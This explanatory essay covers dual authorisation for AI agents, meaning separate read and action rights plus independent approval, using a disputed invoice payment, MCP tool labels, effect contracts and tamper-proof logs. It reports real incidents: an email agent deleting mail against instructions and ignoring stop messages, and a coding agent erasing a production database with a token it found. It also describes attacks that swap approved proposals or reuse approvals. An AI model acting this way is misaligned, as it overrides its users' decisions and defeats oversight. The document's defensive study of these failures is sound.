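# Separating what an AI agent may read from what it may do: dual authorisation for payments, contracts and privacy changes

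## What are data-access rights, action rights and dual authorisation?

Dual authorisation for AI agents limits what they can do with the accounts their users let them access. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. The agent receives permission to read information separately from permission to act, and an action with serious consequences also needs approval from a party other than the agent. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, links the risks of agents to the "diverse data sets, tools, and applications" they can access, and calls for identification and authorisation controls to reduce those risks.

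The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. To get anything done, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, such as the name of a payment function followed by an amount and an account number. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to cover both looking up an invoice and paying it. The paper also cites a survey of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The survey found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take action.

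### An invoice with a new bank account

Suppose a small company uses an AI office assistant that reads its inbox and supplier records. The assistant finds an invoice for £4,800 from a long-standing supplier, but the bank account on the invoice differs from the one in the records. The assistant cannot tell from the inbox whether the supplier has changed banks or a fraudster has broken into the supplier's email and changed the account number on a genuine invoice.

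If its login allows, the assistant could pay the invoice and sign the supplier's renewal contract, which arrived the same week. It could also share a private folder of company documents with the supplier, who has asked to see it.

So far the assistant has used only data-access rights, which are permissions to retrieve or view information. Paying, signing and sharing require action rights, which are permissions to cause an effect outside the agent, such as moving money, sending a message or changing a setting. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) distinguished similarly between permission to READ and permission to WRITE. They also listed unauthorised release of information and unauthorised modification as separate violations, and noted that an intruder can change information without seeing it. Either kind of right can therefore be granted without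 the other. For example, the assistant could have access to the inbox but no power to make payments, while a payroll program could make payments without opening any email.

### Why one login carries both

A bank or mail provider decides whether to allow a request in two steps. It first checks a credential, usually a password or a digital token, to establish which account is making the request (authentication). It then looks up that account's permissions (authorisation). Surapani and colleagues warn against conflating the two, because a provider can be certain which agent sent a request and still not know whether the agent has authority to make it for this person or this task.

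An ordinary office account makes it easy to confuse data-access rights with action rights, because the company set its permissions for an employee. A finance manager needs to read invoices and pay them, so the manager's account allows both. An agent that logs in as the manager can also do both, even if no one meant it to pay.

An assistant that uses a manager's login also acts under the manager's name. Security engineers use the word principal for a person, organisation or program that can hold authority and be identified as the one using it. If the assistant makes a payment through that login, the bank's records show the manager as the principal, and an investigator may struggle to find out who chose the payment. Microsoft advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose.

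A separate identity does not keep an agent's permissions small, though. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role, the work expands to fixing the problems it finds, and the team then grants more permissions than it intended and moves on. The office assistant's permissions could easily grow the same way if someone set it up to flag odd invoices and a colleague asked a month later for it to pay the normal ones too.

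The textbook remedy is least privilege, the rule that a party receives only the permissions its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, applies the rule both to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that fits agents well enough. While the assistant only flags invoices, least privilege is enough to keep it from paying them, because flagging requires no power to pay. Once the task includes paying, the assistant rightly holds that power, and least privilege does not settle whether this £4,800 should go to this account.

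### Three meanings of the term

"Dual authorisation" can refer to at least three arrangements, and an office could adopt any one of them without the others.

In its oldest sense, dual authorisation means that two people approve one action. NIST uses the term this way and gives "two-person control" as a synonym. At the company, the finance manager and a director would both sign off the £4,800. Amazon's cloud service has a version that requires a set number of people from an approval team to agree before a protected operation runs. This arrangement restricts only the actions it covers. An agent's login might still let it read everything the company has and take other actions that nobody thought to make subject to dual approval.

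In another sense, the company grants data access and action separately. The assistant would read the inbox with one credential and need a different one, with its own limits, to reach the bank. Microsoft recommends something close to this, with different roles or tools for reading and writing, for workflows that both gather evidence and fix the problems found. The weakness is that an agent holding both grants can use one straight after the other.

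Dual authorisation can also mean consent from both the user and the platform on which the agent acts, a usage found in China. If the assistant logged in to the supplier's ordering site, both the company and the site's operator would have to agree. Even with both consents, the assistant could still place orders that nobody checks.

From here on, dual authorisation means separate grants for data and for action, plus independent approval of each consequential action. Both parts are needed because, without separate grants, the assistant could reach the bank through the manager's login and bypass the approval. An assistant that had both grants but needed no approval could pay the fraudster as easily as the supplier.

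In the invoice example, the assistant reads the invoice and the supplier record under its data-access right. It then proposes a payment, naming the payee, the amount and the account. The proposal stops at an approval gate, where a rule, a person or another system allows or refuses it. The approver checks the new account against something the invoice could not have altered, perhaps by ringing the supplier on a number the company already had. If the account is genuine, the payment goes through. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a design method for company agents, the model likewise proposes an action, and a control outside the model authorises it, holds it for approval or denies it.

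How much an agent may do without asking is a matter of choice. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system in which agents help scientists run computing workflows. At the strictest setting, "assist", the agent can answer questions and suggest changes, but users must make any changes themselves. On "autopilot", it acts without asking. On the default setting, "approve", it can edit files freely inside the user's project directories, but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory or submitting any workflow. A company could avoid the problem of action rights by giving its assistant the strictest setting, but its staff would then have to make every payment themselves.

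### Older forms of the idea

Institutions split sensitive tasks between people long before they used software. Under the two-person rule, a critical operation requires two authorised people. In a US Minuteman missile crew, both operators must check a launch order against a sealed code, which they keep in a safe with two locks, and each operator can open only one lock. Each then turns a launch key, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks use a milder form, known as maker-checker, in which one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it. In a company without an assistant, a clerk would type in the supplier's new account number and the manager would release the money.

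Saltzer and Schroeder included the two-key idea in their principles for computer design, calling it separation of privilege, and credited R. Needham with noticing its relevance to computers in 1973. They argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is sturdier than one that needs only one, because different keyholders, which can be programs as well as organisations or people, can hold the keys. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat it. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the firing of a nuclear weapon.

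In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on the integrity of commercial data, the source of the Clark-Wilson model. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which records a meeting that October, Clark and Wilson suggested that security research had served the defence establishment's need for confidentiality at the expense of the integrity that businesses needed. Roughly, companies had to worry about who could change a file as well as who could read it.

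Clark and Wilson based their policy on separation of duties, audit trails and "well-formed transactions". Separation of duties means that no single party can carry out every step of a sensitive task. A well-formed transaction changes data only through approved steps that keep the books consistent, so a clerk cannot type a new balance into the ledger. The office assistant raises both the military worry and the commercial one, since it reads confidential mail and could alter the accounts.

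NIST lists separation of duties and dual authorisation as separate controls. Separation of duties divides functions among different individuals or roles. For instance, the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. Dual authorisation requires two authorised individuals to approve a command or action before it runs. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to reduce the risk of collusion, and tells organisations to consider the delay it can cause when public safety calls for an immediate response.

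### When the maker is a program

Maker-checker assumes that the maker is someone like a clerk, who fills in a fixed form, knows the supplier a little, and could lose their job over a fraud. An agent fits this role badly. Microsoft says agents plan and chain actions across systems "while no single human explicitly approves each step". An agent with access to mail, files and a ticketing system may look low-risk in each one, yet it can combine them into an action that nobody authorised as a whole.

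An agent also splits the clerk's job, which one person did, among several parties. Surapani and colleagues observe that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. In the example, the manager types "deal with this week's invoices", the model decides that this includes the £4,800, the surrounding software holds the bank token, and the bank receives an order that looks correct in every way. The manager asked for the invoices to be dealt with, but it is much less clear whether that request covered this payment.

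Physical safeguards also weaken with AI agents. The Minuteman key slots work because one person can't turn both keys at once. A program that holds both passwords can give both approvals itself, so different parties have to issue and store the credentials.

How new all this is remains open to argument. NIST holds that many weak practices around agents repeat problems that have troubled identity management for decades, and Surapani and colleagues concede that none of the principles they apply is new. That seems right about the principles. The difficulty lies in applying them to a maker that picks its own steps, and people in the field do not treat it as solved. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who put permission frameworks for agents third among the most important priorities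 in AI security. (Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security or oversight tools, as the paper discloses.)

### The claim and its premises

Dual authorisation appeals because it promises to leave decisions with people even when software does the work. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The agent cannot carry out a consequential action alone.
2. The approver is independent of the agent.
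3. The approver understands the action.
4. Therefore the human decides.

Premise 1 is harder to satisfy than it looks. Saltzer and Schroeder asked how one would establish whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. One would have to check O'Hara's current permissions and also whether O'Hara can change them, or change who may change them. Likewise, a company that has blocked the assistant from paying must also check whether the assistant can edit the list of approvers. *PegasusAI Studio* requires a prompt for certain writes because an agent that rewrote its own configuration could change its permissions. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* adds that an agent must not get around a refusal by using another tool or another agent.

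Premise 2 requires the second approver to have information about the payment beyond the assistant's own summary. If the manager relies only on that summary, any mistake in it becomes the manager's mistake too, and both approvals depend on the assistant's reading of one email.

NIST's control on system changes, *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, provides an official standard for premise 3. It requires two qualified individuals with the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. A finance manager probably meets that standard for an invoice, but may not for a renewal contract with an altered liability clause or a folder setting whose effect depends on the folder's subfolders.

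The conclusion also assumes that the approver is a person, which the premises do not state. A spending rule or a second AI system could serve as the approval gate and satisfy premises 1 and 2 without any human looking at the payment. Even a human approver decides only on the requests the assistant sends. A manager who receives a request to pay £4,800 can refuse it, but the assistant chose to ask about the payment and not about the changed bank account.

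## Where does reading end and acting begin?

The office assistant in the invoice example reads an inbox and then proposes a payment, so a right to read and a right to act are enough to describe what it does. Many tools fit this division less well. A single call can both fetch information and change something, and "action" covers saving a note as well as paying £4,800.

Stein (2026) sorted the 177,436 tools surveyed in *How are AI agents used?* into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Judging by downloads, action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, but this category is very broad and includes file editors, email senders and drone controls. Experts at a NIST workshop suggested classifying tools by what they do, by the access they have (including whether they can write),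 or by risk. For dual authorisation, it is more useful to ask whether anyone can still stop the action, which suggests four steps.

### Four steps

| Step | What the agent does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Retrieves or views information and changes nothing outside itself | Opens the invoice and the supplier record |
| Draft or propose | Prepares an action that has no effect until another party releases it | Fills in a payment order for £4,800 and leaves it unsent |
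| Commit | Causes an effect outside itself | Sends the payment |
| Change permissions | Alters who may read, draft, commit or approve | Shares the private folder, or edits the list of approvers |

Reading requires a data-access right. Committing and changing permissions require action rights, and both should need approval first. Drafting is the hardest step to classify as either reading or acting. Saving a draft changes a file, so it could strictly be called an action, but dual authorisation only works if the agent can write proposals freely. Changing permissions is strictly a kind of commit, but it is treated as a separate step because it can alter the outcome of every later check.

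The steps do not rank commits by seriousness. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) sorts effects by whether they can be reversed. Reads count as trivially reversible, some writes as reversible with some effort, and payments and disclosures as irreversible. The paper would require fresh human approval only for irreversible effects. Under that scheme, the assistant could rename a file without asking but would need the manager's approval to pay the £4,800, although both are commits.

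### Five hard cases

Suppose the assistant checks the supplier's new bank account on a website that validates account numbers. The web address it requests includes the number, so the site's operator receives the number before returning anything. If the assistant put a paragraph of a confidential contract into the address, the operator would receive that too. Programmers call this request a fetch, and most people would consider it reading. Wei and Xiong use it as an example of a call whose real effect a check on the tool's name would miss. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, hold that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it, and that even passing records to a hosted processing service needs separate authority. By that standard, a fetch whose address contains private data is a commit, regardless of what the agent wanted to learn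 from it.

Queries can also cost money or leave traces. A credit check on a new customer may incur a fee and add an entry to the customer's file that other lenders can see. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather tool that also stores the city in the user's history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Another of its examples is a tool for searching files by name that first opens the folder's permissions to every user of the machine. The user gets the search results whether or not the permissions change, but a search that changes them belongs in the bottom row of the table above.

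Opening an email can alert the sender, because some messages request a read receipt and others contain a tiny image that the mail program must fetch from the sender's server. If a fraudster sent the invoice, this confirms that the address is live. The assistant may also mark the message as read, so that the manager never notices it. These are small actions, and a company would be foolish to demand a signature for each one. It can instead block remote images and receipts, so that opening a message is only a read.

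A draft becomes a commit once other people can act on it, so the effect of a save command depends on whether the folder is private or shared. If the assistant saves a contract with a new price in a folder that the supplier can open, the supplier may start ordering stock. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) catalogues failures of this sort. In one, an offer letter goes out before the company has finished approving it. In another, a supplier acts on an offer that the company later withdraws, and the withdrawal does not undo what the supplier did.

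*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an assistant that reads a user's bank activity to help with a trip budget, although the user's task never authorised it. Yan calls this data overreach, meaning access to data beyond the assigned task. A gate that examines only commits would not detect it, because the assistant has changed nothing and informed nobody. Wei and Xiong's label for reads, "trivially reversible", looks wrong here because the read cannot be undone. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access stops future reads but does not remove what the agent's workflow has already stored.

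A company can handle four of these cases by checking what the particular call does and classifying it by the most consequential step it reaches. This doesn't work for the bank records, because the agent only reads them. For those, the company needs narrow data-access rights and perhaps an approval gate on the most sensitive sources. Yan's classification handles this case by recording the sensitivity of the data separately from the type of action.

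### Who writes the labels

Deployed systems mostly rely on labels that someone attached beforehand, instead of judging each call as it arrives. OAuth, the standard for granting one application access to another, calls these labels scopes. When the company connects its assistant to a mailbox, the mail provider lists the scopes the assistant has requested, such as reading or sending mail. If the company agrees, the provider issues a token carrying those scopes and checks it on later requests. The provider decides which scopes exist, and many providers use something like read, write and admin.

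The provider also enforces scopes, so an assistant with a read-only token cannot send mail through that provider. But scopes are coarse. One write scope can cover both saving a draft and sending it, so it does not separate drafting from committing. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service would correctly find that permission valid and deliver the summary to Bob too if the agent addressed it to him.

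The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard has a different kind of label. Each tool can carry four yes-or-no hints:

- whether it is read-only;
- whether its changes are destructive;
- whether an agent can safely repeat the call;
- whether it deals with outside parties.

The hints are filled in by the developer of the server, the program that offers the tool. If the developer leaves them blank, the standard applies its most cautious defaults, so an unlabelled tool counts as able to make destructive changes. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) stress that the hints enforce nothing. Someone could mark a tool read-only and have it delete files, so applications must not rely on a server's hints unless there is reason to trust that server. The maintainers acknowledge that, in practice, most applications treat the fact that a user installed a server as reason enough.

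Many tool authors leave the hints out. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry and found at least one hint on 74%. But one publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and had filled in every hint on all of them. Of the other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), which sampled servers at random, found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools.

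The servers in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* split cleanly into 72 that label every tool and 122 that label none, so a missing hint probably reflects the server author's habits more than the tool itself.

Applications rarely use the hints. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because some asked the user about every call and the others ignored the mark.

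Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if applications followed the standard's pessimistic assumption and asked the user about every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications. The share of pairs in which the tool runs with no enforced human approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Most of that gain comes from treating a missing label as a warning, and little of it from labels the tools' developers wrote. The remaining 5.4% involve destructive tools labelled read-only or non-destructive. Users would also be interrupted more often. Among tools that looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

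### Whether anyone checks them

Yan notes that no central authority verifies that an MCP tool's name and description cover everything it does. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the registry does not record versions of tool definitions, so nobody can tell from its data whether a tool has started behaving differently. In the fields where the registry does keep versions, 40.6% of servers with more than one version had changed their meaning or destination under the same name.

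Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare the descriptions of 17,030 tools on Python servers with the code behind them, and found a mismatch in 1,907, or 11.2%. Mismatched tools appeared on 35% of the servers. The most common fault was a description that promised functions the code lacked, which wastes an agent's time but seldom endangers anyone. Undeclared side effects, which matter most here, made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or roughly 470 tools.

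The researchers checked 400 of their method's verdicts by hand. The model had wrongly flagged 8 of 200 tools and wrongly cleared 5 of another 200. If those rates hold across the whole collection, the true number of mismatches is about 300 higher than the count. The study covers only tools whose code the researchers could obtain, whereas a company that connects to a remote service usually has only the description.

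### Yan's labelling experiment

Someone other than the server's author could write the labels, and Yan tested whether a language model can. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled each tool with the types of action it can perform, such as reading, sending, spending or deleting. They also recorded how sensitive its data was and whether the tool affected anyone besides the user. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 to 0.89 on measures where 1 means perfect agreement.

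Four automatic methods were then tested on how well they reproduced the action labels. An exact match means the method found every labelled action type and no others. A main-action match means it identified the main action correctly, even if secondary labels were missing or extra.

| Method | Exact match | Main-action match |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with written definitions | 72.5% | 90.0% |
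| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad read, write or admin scope, as in OAuth | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Labels copied from the most similarly worded tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

Yan had used 20 of the 120 tools to refine the model's instructions. The model's exact agreement on the other 100 was 69.0%, which is the fairer figure.

Scopes matched the main action about three times in four, so they usually separated reading from writing. Their 16.7% result reflects failures at finer distinctions, because a broad scope expands into a whole group of actions when the tool performs only one or two. A company that wants its assistant to draft messages but never send them needs those finer distinctions.

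Yan also simulated a user who forbids a whole category, such as spending. The model's labels failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring the model's low-confidence answers to the user cut the misses only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five of the tools received different action labels across runs.

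Yan chose hard cases on purpose, so the miss rate on an ordinary set of tools might well be lower. But the test was generous in another respect, because the human labellers saw only each tool's name, description and input format, not its code. The scores therefore measure agreement about what a description means. A weather tool that secretly stores queries would count as correctly labelled if the model and the labellers all called it a read. The model also labelled whole tools rather than individual calls, so it could not distinguish a harmless fetch from one that sends out a contract in the web address. Yan concludes that the method is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

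### Authorising effects instead of tool names

Wei and Xiong argue that the label should be attached to effects, because "a permission names an interface; an effect names a consequence", and people care about consequences. They propose that the company grant a set of effects for each task. An effect consists of an action, the resource it touches, any recipients and, where relevant, an amount. Each tool would come with an effect contract, which describes everything a given call could cause, including effects on third parties. Zhou and Zhang proposed such contracts as a research direction, and Wei and Xiong build a formal model on them.

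Let G be the set of effects the company has granted, K the set the contract lists for a particular call, and E the set the call causes. The software allows the call only if K ⊆ G, meaning that everything in K is also in G, and it refuses any call that has no contract. If the contract is complete, then E ⊆ K, so E ⊆ G, and the call causes only effects the company has granted. The proof also requires every effect to pass through an enforcement point, a component outside the model that can block the call.

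Suppose the company's grant covers payments of up to £5,000 to the bank account in the supplier record. The assistant proposes paying £4,800 to the account on the invoice. It uses the same payment tool as last month, so a rule based on tool names would allow it. But the effect would be a payment to a different account, which the grant doesn't cover, so the software stops it. If the grant had covered payments "to the supplier", software that took the payee's name from the invoice would have allowed the payment.

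Classifying operations by their effects also handles most of the hard cases better. A web fetch that includes an account number counts as a disclosure to the site's operator, and saving to a shared folder counts as a disclosure to the folder's members. Reading bank records is also an effect, so the agent may do it only if the task's grant includes it.

All of this depends on E ⊆ K, the assumption that the contract lists every effect the tool can produce. Zhou and Zhang explain that if a contract omits effects, the software may miss unauthorised ones, and if it lists effects the tool cannot produce, the software blocks useful work. A tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service needs a new contract, even if its name and inputs stay the same. Wei and Xiong concede that a wrong contract breaks their guarantee silently. They specify the model but do not measure it in operation.

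They propose that the service's operator, or an auditor authorised by the operator, sign each contract for a named version of the service. A public log would record every contract, so that an operator could not secretly show different ones to different customers. This would improve on MCP hints, since someone would be accountable for the description and a declared update would void it. But a signature that proves who wrote a contract doesn't prove that the contract is true, and the signer would often be the same party that writes the hints today. The software would also learn the version from the service itself, so it would not detect a code change if the operator kept the same version number. Signed contracts could therefore contain the same kinds of mismatches that Shi and colleagues found.

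The idea is even harder to apply to general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. An accurate contract for a browser tool would have to list nearly everything a person can do online, so a company would end up either refusing the tool or allowing almost everything. Stein found that general-purpose tools drove the rise in action tools. Zhou and Zhang describe one response, a system called ceLLMate that checks at a lower level. It intercepts the browser's requests and links an action, such as making a purchase, to the requests that carry it out. The software can then check the purchase instead of the click, provided that someone has mapped the site's requests correctly.

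## How is the split enforced, from proposal to execution?

Tool labels and effect contracts restrict nothing until some component refuses calls because of them. The simplest option is to rely on the agent. The company could put "never pay anything until I confirm" at the top of the office assistant's instructions, and the assistant would probably ask first most of the time. But the model processes that instruction as text, along with the invoice, the emails and everything else in its context. It can still write the payment call, and if the assistant's login allows payments, the bank will carry it out. A boundary works regardless of what the model writes. For example, an assistant with no bank credential can't pay anyone, even if its instructions tell it to.

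### An inbox and a database

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the agent's software had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version. The shorter version left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

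A screenshot in Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, shows that she then sent the agent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept running commands. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and stop it there. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake".

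Compaction explains why the first instruction failed, but not why the messages telling the agent to stop also failed, since they had only just arrived. Either the model disregarded them or the software didn't pass them on in time. Like the first instruction, they could not block a deletion. Without permission to delete emails, the agent could still have suggested what to delete, and Yue would have lost nothing.

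Two months later an agent erased the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, who founded PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to its hosting company, Railway, deleted both the database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane wrote that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the specific safety rules it had broken. It had evidently received the rules, but they did not prevent the deletion.

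In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident. The agent deleted a database, without being told to, as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. It used a token it found on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, though Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but the agent used the API, the interface for programs, which deleted data immediately.

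Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage at 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. That diagnosis seems more useful, since a token with narrower permissions would have stopped the call whatever the model had decided. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude taking unintended actions, some by working around a restriction, though with minimal real-world impact so far.

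### Following the £4,800

A system with real boundaries would divide the invoice payment among several parties and give each one only what its stage requires.

| Stage | Who carries it out | What that party can use |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The assistant | A read-only credential for the inbox and supplier records |
| Propose | The assistant | A form for payment proposals, with no connection to the bank |
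| Check | A rules program | The supplier records and the history of past payments |
| Approve | The finance manager | The proposal, and a phone number from the company's own files |
| Execute | A payment program | The only copy of the bank credential |
| Log | A logging program | The only permission to write to the log |

The assistant can read the invoice and the supplier record but cannot edit either. This protects the records from mistakes and also from fraud. The rules program will compare the invoice with the supplier record, so an assistant that could edit the account number in that record could make a fraudulent invoice pass. The bank credential must also be out of the assistant's reach. Keeping it out of the assistant's instructions is not enough if a copy sits in a file on the same computer. The PocketOS agent got its token from such a file.

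The assistant then fills in a proposal with set fields:

- payee: the supplier's number in the company's records;
- account: the new account number on the invoice;
- amount: £4,800;
- purpose: payment of this invoice, identified by its number.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and tested a similar system for agents that run commands and edit files. Jing calls the agent's proposals structured intents. Each one names an operation from a fixed list and puts the details in set fields, so the checking program doesn't have to interpret prose or code to work out what the agent proposes.

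The rules program is ordinary code with no language model, and it always returns the same answer for the same proposal and records. Jing's version has three answers: allow, refuse, or refer to a person. The company might allow payments of up to £5,000 to an account on file, refuse payments to any payee missing from its records, and refer everything else to a person. Here the payee and the amount pass, but the account doesn't match, so the program holds the payment and sends it to the finance manager.

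Surapani and colleagues argue against asking approvers "Allow this action?", because approvers cannot tell from the question what authority the agent would be using. They propose showing the operation, its details and the sources that influenced it, with options to edit or refuse. In this case the manager would see the old and new account numbers side by side, with a note that the new one came from an email attachment. The manager calls the supplier on the phone number in the company's files and approves the change after the supplier confirms it is genuine.

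The approval goes to the payment program, which has no inbox and accepts no instructions in prose. It sends only payments that match a valid approval. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system for running agents, developed at Amazon, that applies the same principle to the agent's tools. The software offers the model only the tools that its permissions cover, so the assistant would have no payment tool. A malicious email could still persuade the model to ask for a payment, but it could not add the tool. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacked model can still do damage within its permissions, and that a person can still approve a bad request.

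### A log the agent cannot alter

The log records the proposal, the rules program's answer, the manager's approval and the bank's response. Investigators will need it if the payment turns out to be wrong, and in Jing's system the executor also looks up the earlier decision in the log before it runs anything. If the assistant could write to the log, it could add an approval that the manager never gave. Jing therefore keeps the log, the rules and the checking program where the agent can't change them.

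A protected log can still be incomplete. When Jing had two programs write to the log at once, the log lost 9.66% of the records, and with eight it lost 31.32%. Making the programs take turns eliminated the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A company testing its assistant on one invoice at a time would miss this problem.

Crashes create a different problem, because a restarted system may repeat a payment. In L3M, the software records each action before starting it, so that after a restart it can identify which actions were unfinished. But Eisenach and colleagues point out that carrying out an action on an outside system and recording its result are two separate operations. Suppose the bank accepts the £4,800 payment and the company's computer fails before logging the response. After the restart, the payment program finds an approved payment with no recorded result. If it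 tries again, the supplier may receive £9,600. The program should instead check with the bank whether the payment went through, or attach a unique reference to each payment so that the bank can recognise a repeat.

### What makes an approval valid

If the manager's approval is only a "yes" attached to the assistant's session, it can authorise payments the manager never considered. A valid approval specifies the exact content being approved, can be used only once, and expires. The payment program checks the approval again when it executes the payment.

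An approval must cover the exact content of a proposal. Suppose it covers only "the payment to the supplier", and a hijacked assistant changes the account number in the stored proposal after the manager has rung the supplier. The approval still appears to apply, and the money goes to the fraudster. Software can prevent this by tying the approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the proposal's data that changes if anyone alters a single digit. In L3M, a person's approval of a build file (a list of commands for assembling a program) is a hash of the bytes that the person read, so any edit invalidates it. A signed payment mandate, which records what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay, can carry similar terms outside the company.

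Jing's first version checked a fingerprint of the stated intention but not of the file that would run, so an attacker could obtain approval, swap the file and run something else. In a live test, two of the seven kinds of tampering deleted a decoy file that Jing had planted. After Jing tied the approval to the file itself, none of the seven ran.

But a fingerprint cannot help if the approval screen shows the assistant's own summary, because the summary might give the old account number while the proposal contains the new one. The screen should take its figures directly from the fingerprinted data.

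An approval that works more than once could authorise the same £4,800 payment again. This could happen by accident if a payment program retries after a slow response. Checking that the payment exactly matches the approval would not prevent this, because the second payment is identical to the first. Jing found that an early version with reusable approvals blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one, and that making them single-use raised this to 100%. Jing also has the executor record that an approval has been used, since a separate program might fail to do so and leave the approval valid.

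Expiry applies to both unanswered requests and unused approvals. If the manager never answers, the request should lapse without payment. Jing's system records an unanswered request as a refusal after a fixed time and attributes it to nobody, so that readers of the log don't think a person made the decision. For an unused approval, suppose the manager approves a payment on Monday, the assistant waits for a missing purchase order, and the company cancels the order on Wednesday. If the purchase order arrives on Friday, an approval with no end date would still release the money.

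A time limit on an approval may not be enough. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can remain valid after its task has finished, and that a call acceptable as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth. Cancelling an order should therefore also cancel its approval, even if the approval has not expired. They also warn against approvals that expire too quickly, because people tire of renewing them and choose a broad "remember my approval" option.

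At execution, the payment program recomputes the fingerprint to detect any change to the proposal since the manager approved it. It should also run the rules again, because circumstances may have changed even if the proposal hasn't. For example, another employee may have paid the invoice by hand an hour earlier, or the company may have frozen all payments to the supplier after learning of a break-in. Without this second check, the payment program would send the £4,800 based on Monday's information.

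Jing separately tested the executor's recheck of the file's fingerprint against 31 attempts to tamper with approved work or to forge, misuse or reuse an approval. The system blocked 19 of them (61.3%) without the recheck and 28 (90.3%) with it. The recheck made no difference to attacks that disguised a dangerous command from the start, because nothing about those changed after approval.

### Where the enforcement point can sit

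The checks described so far all run in the company's own payment system. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put an enforcement point, each with access to different information. The table applies their comparison to the invoice.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool the model names and the details it fills in | Payments that reach the bank by another route |
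| In the software that runs the agent | The whole task, including where the account number came from | Calls made outside that software |
| Around the payment tool | Payee, account and amount | The origin of the account number, and hidden side effects of the tool |
| At a gateway in front of the payment service | The token, its limits and the type of request | What the manager asked for |
| In an operating-system sandbox | Which files, programs and network connections the agent can use | Whether a permitted connection carries the right payment |
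| Inside the bank | The account's permissions and the payment order | The invoice, the agent and usually the person behind the request |

A check close to the model has more information about the task than one close to the payment, but an agent can get round it more easily. A check at the bank is harder to avoid because the bank processes every payment from the company's account, including any that a hijacked assistant sends with a stolen token.

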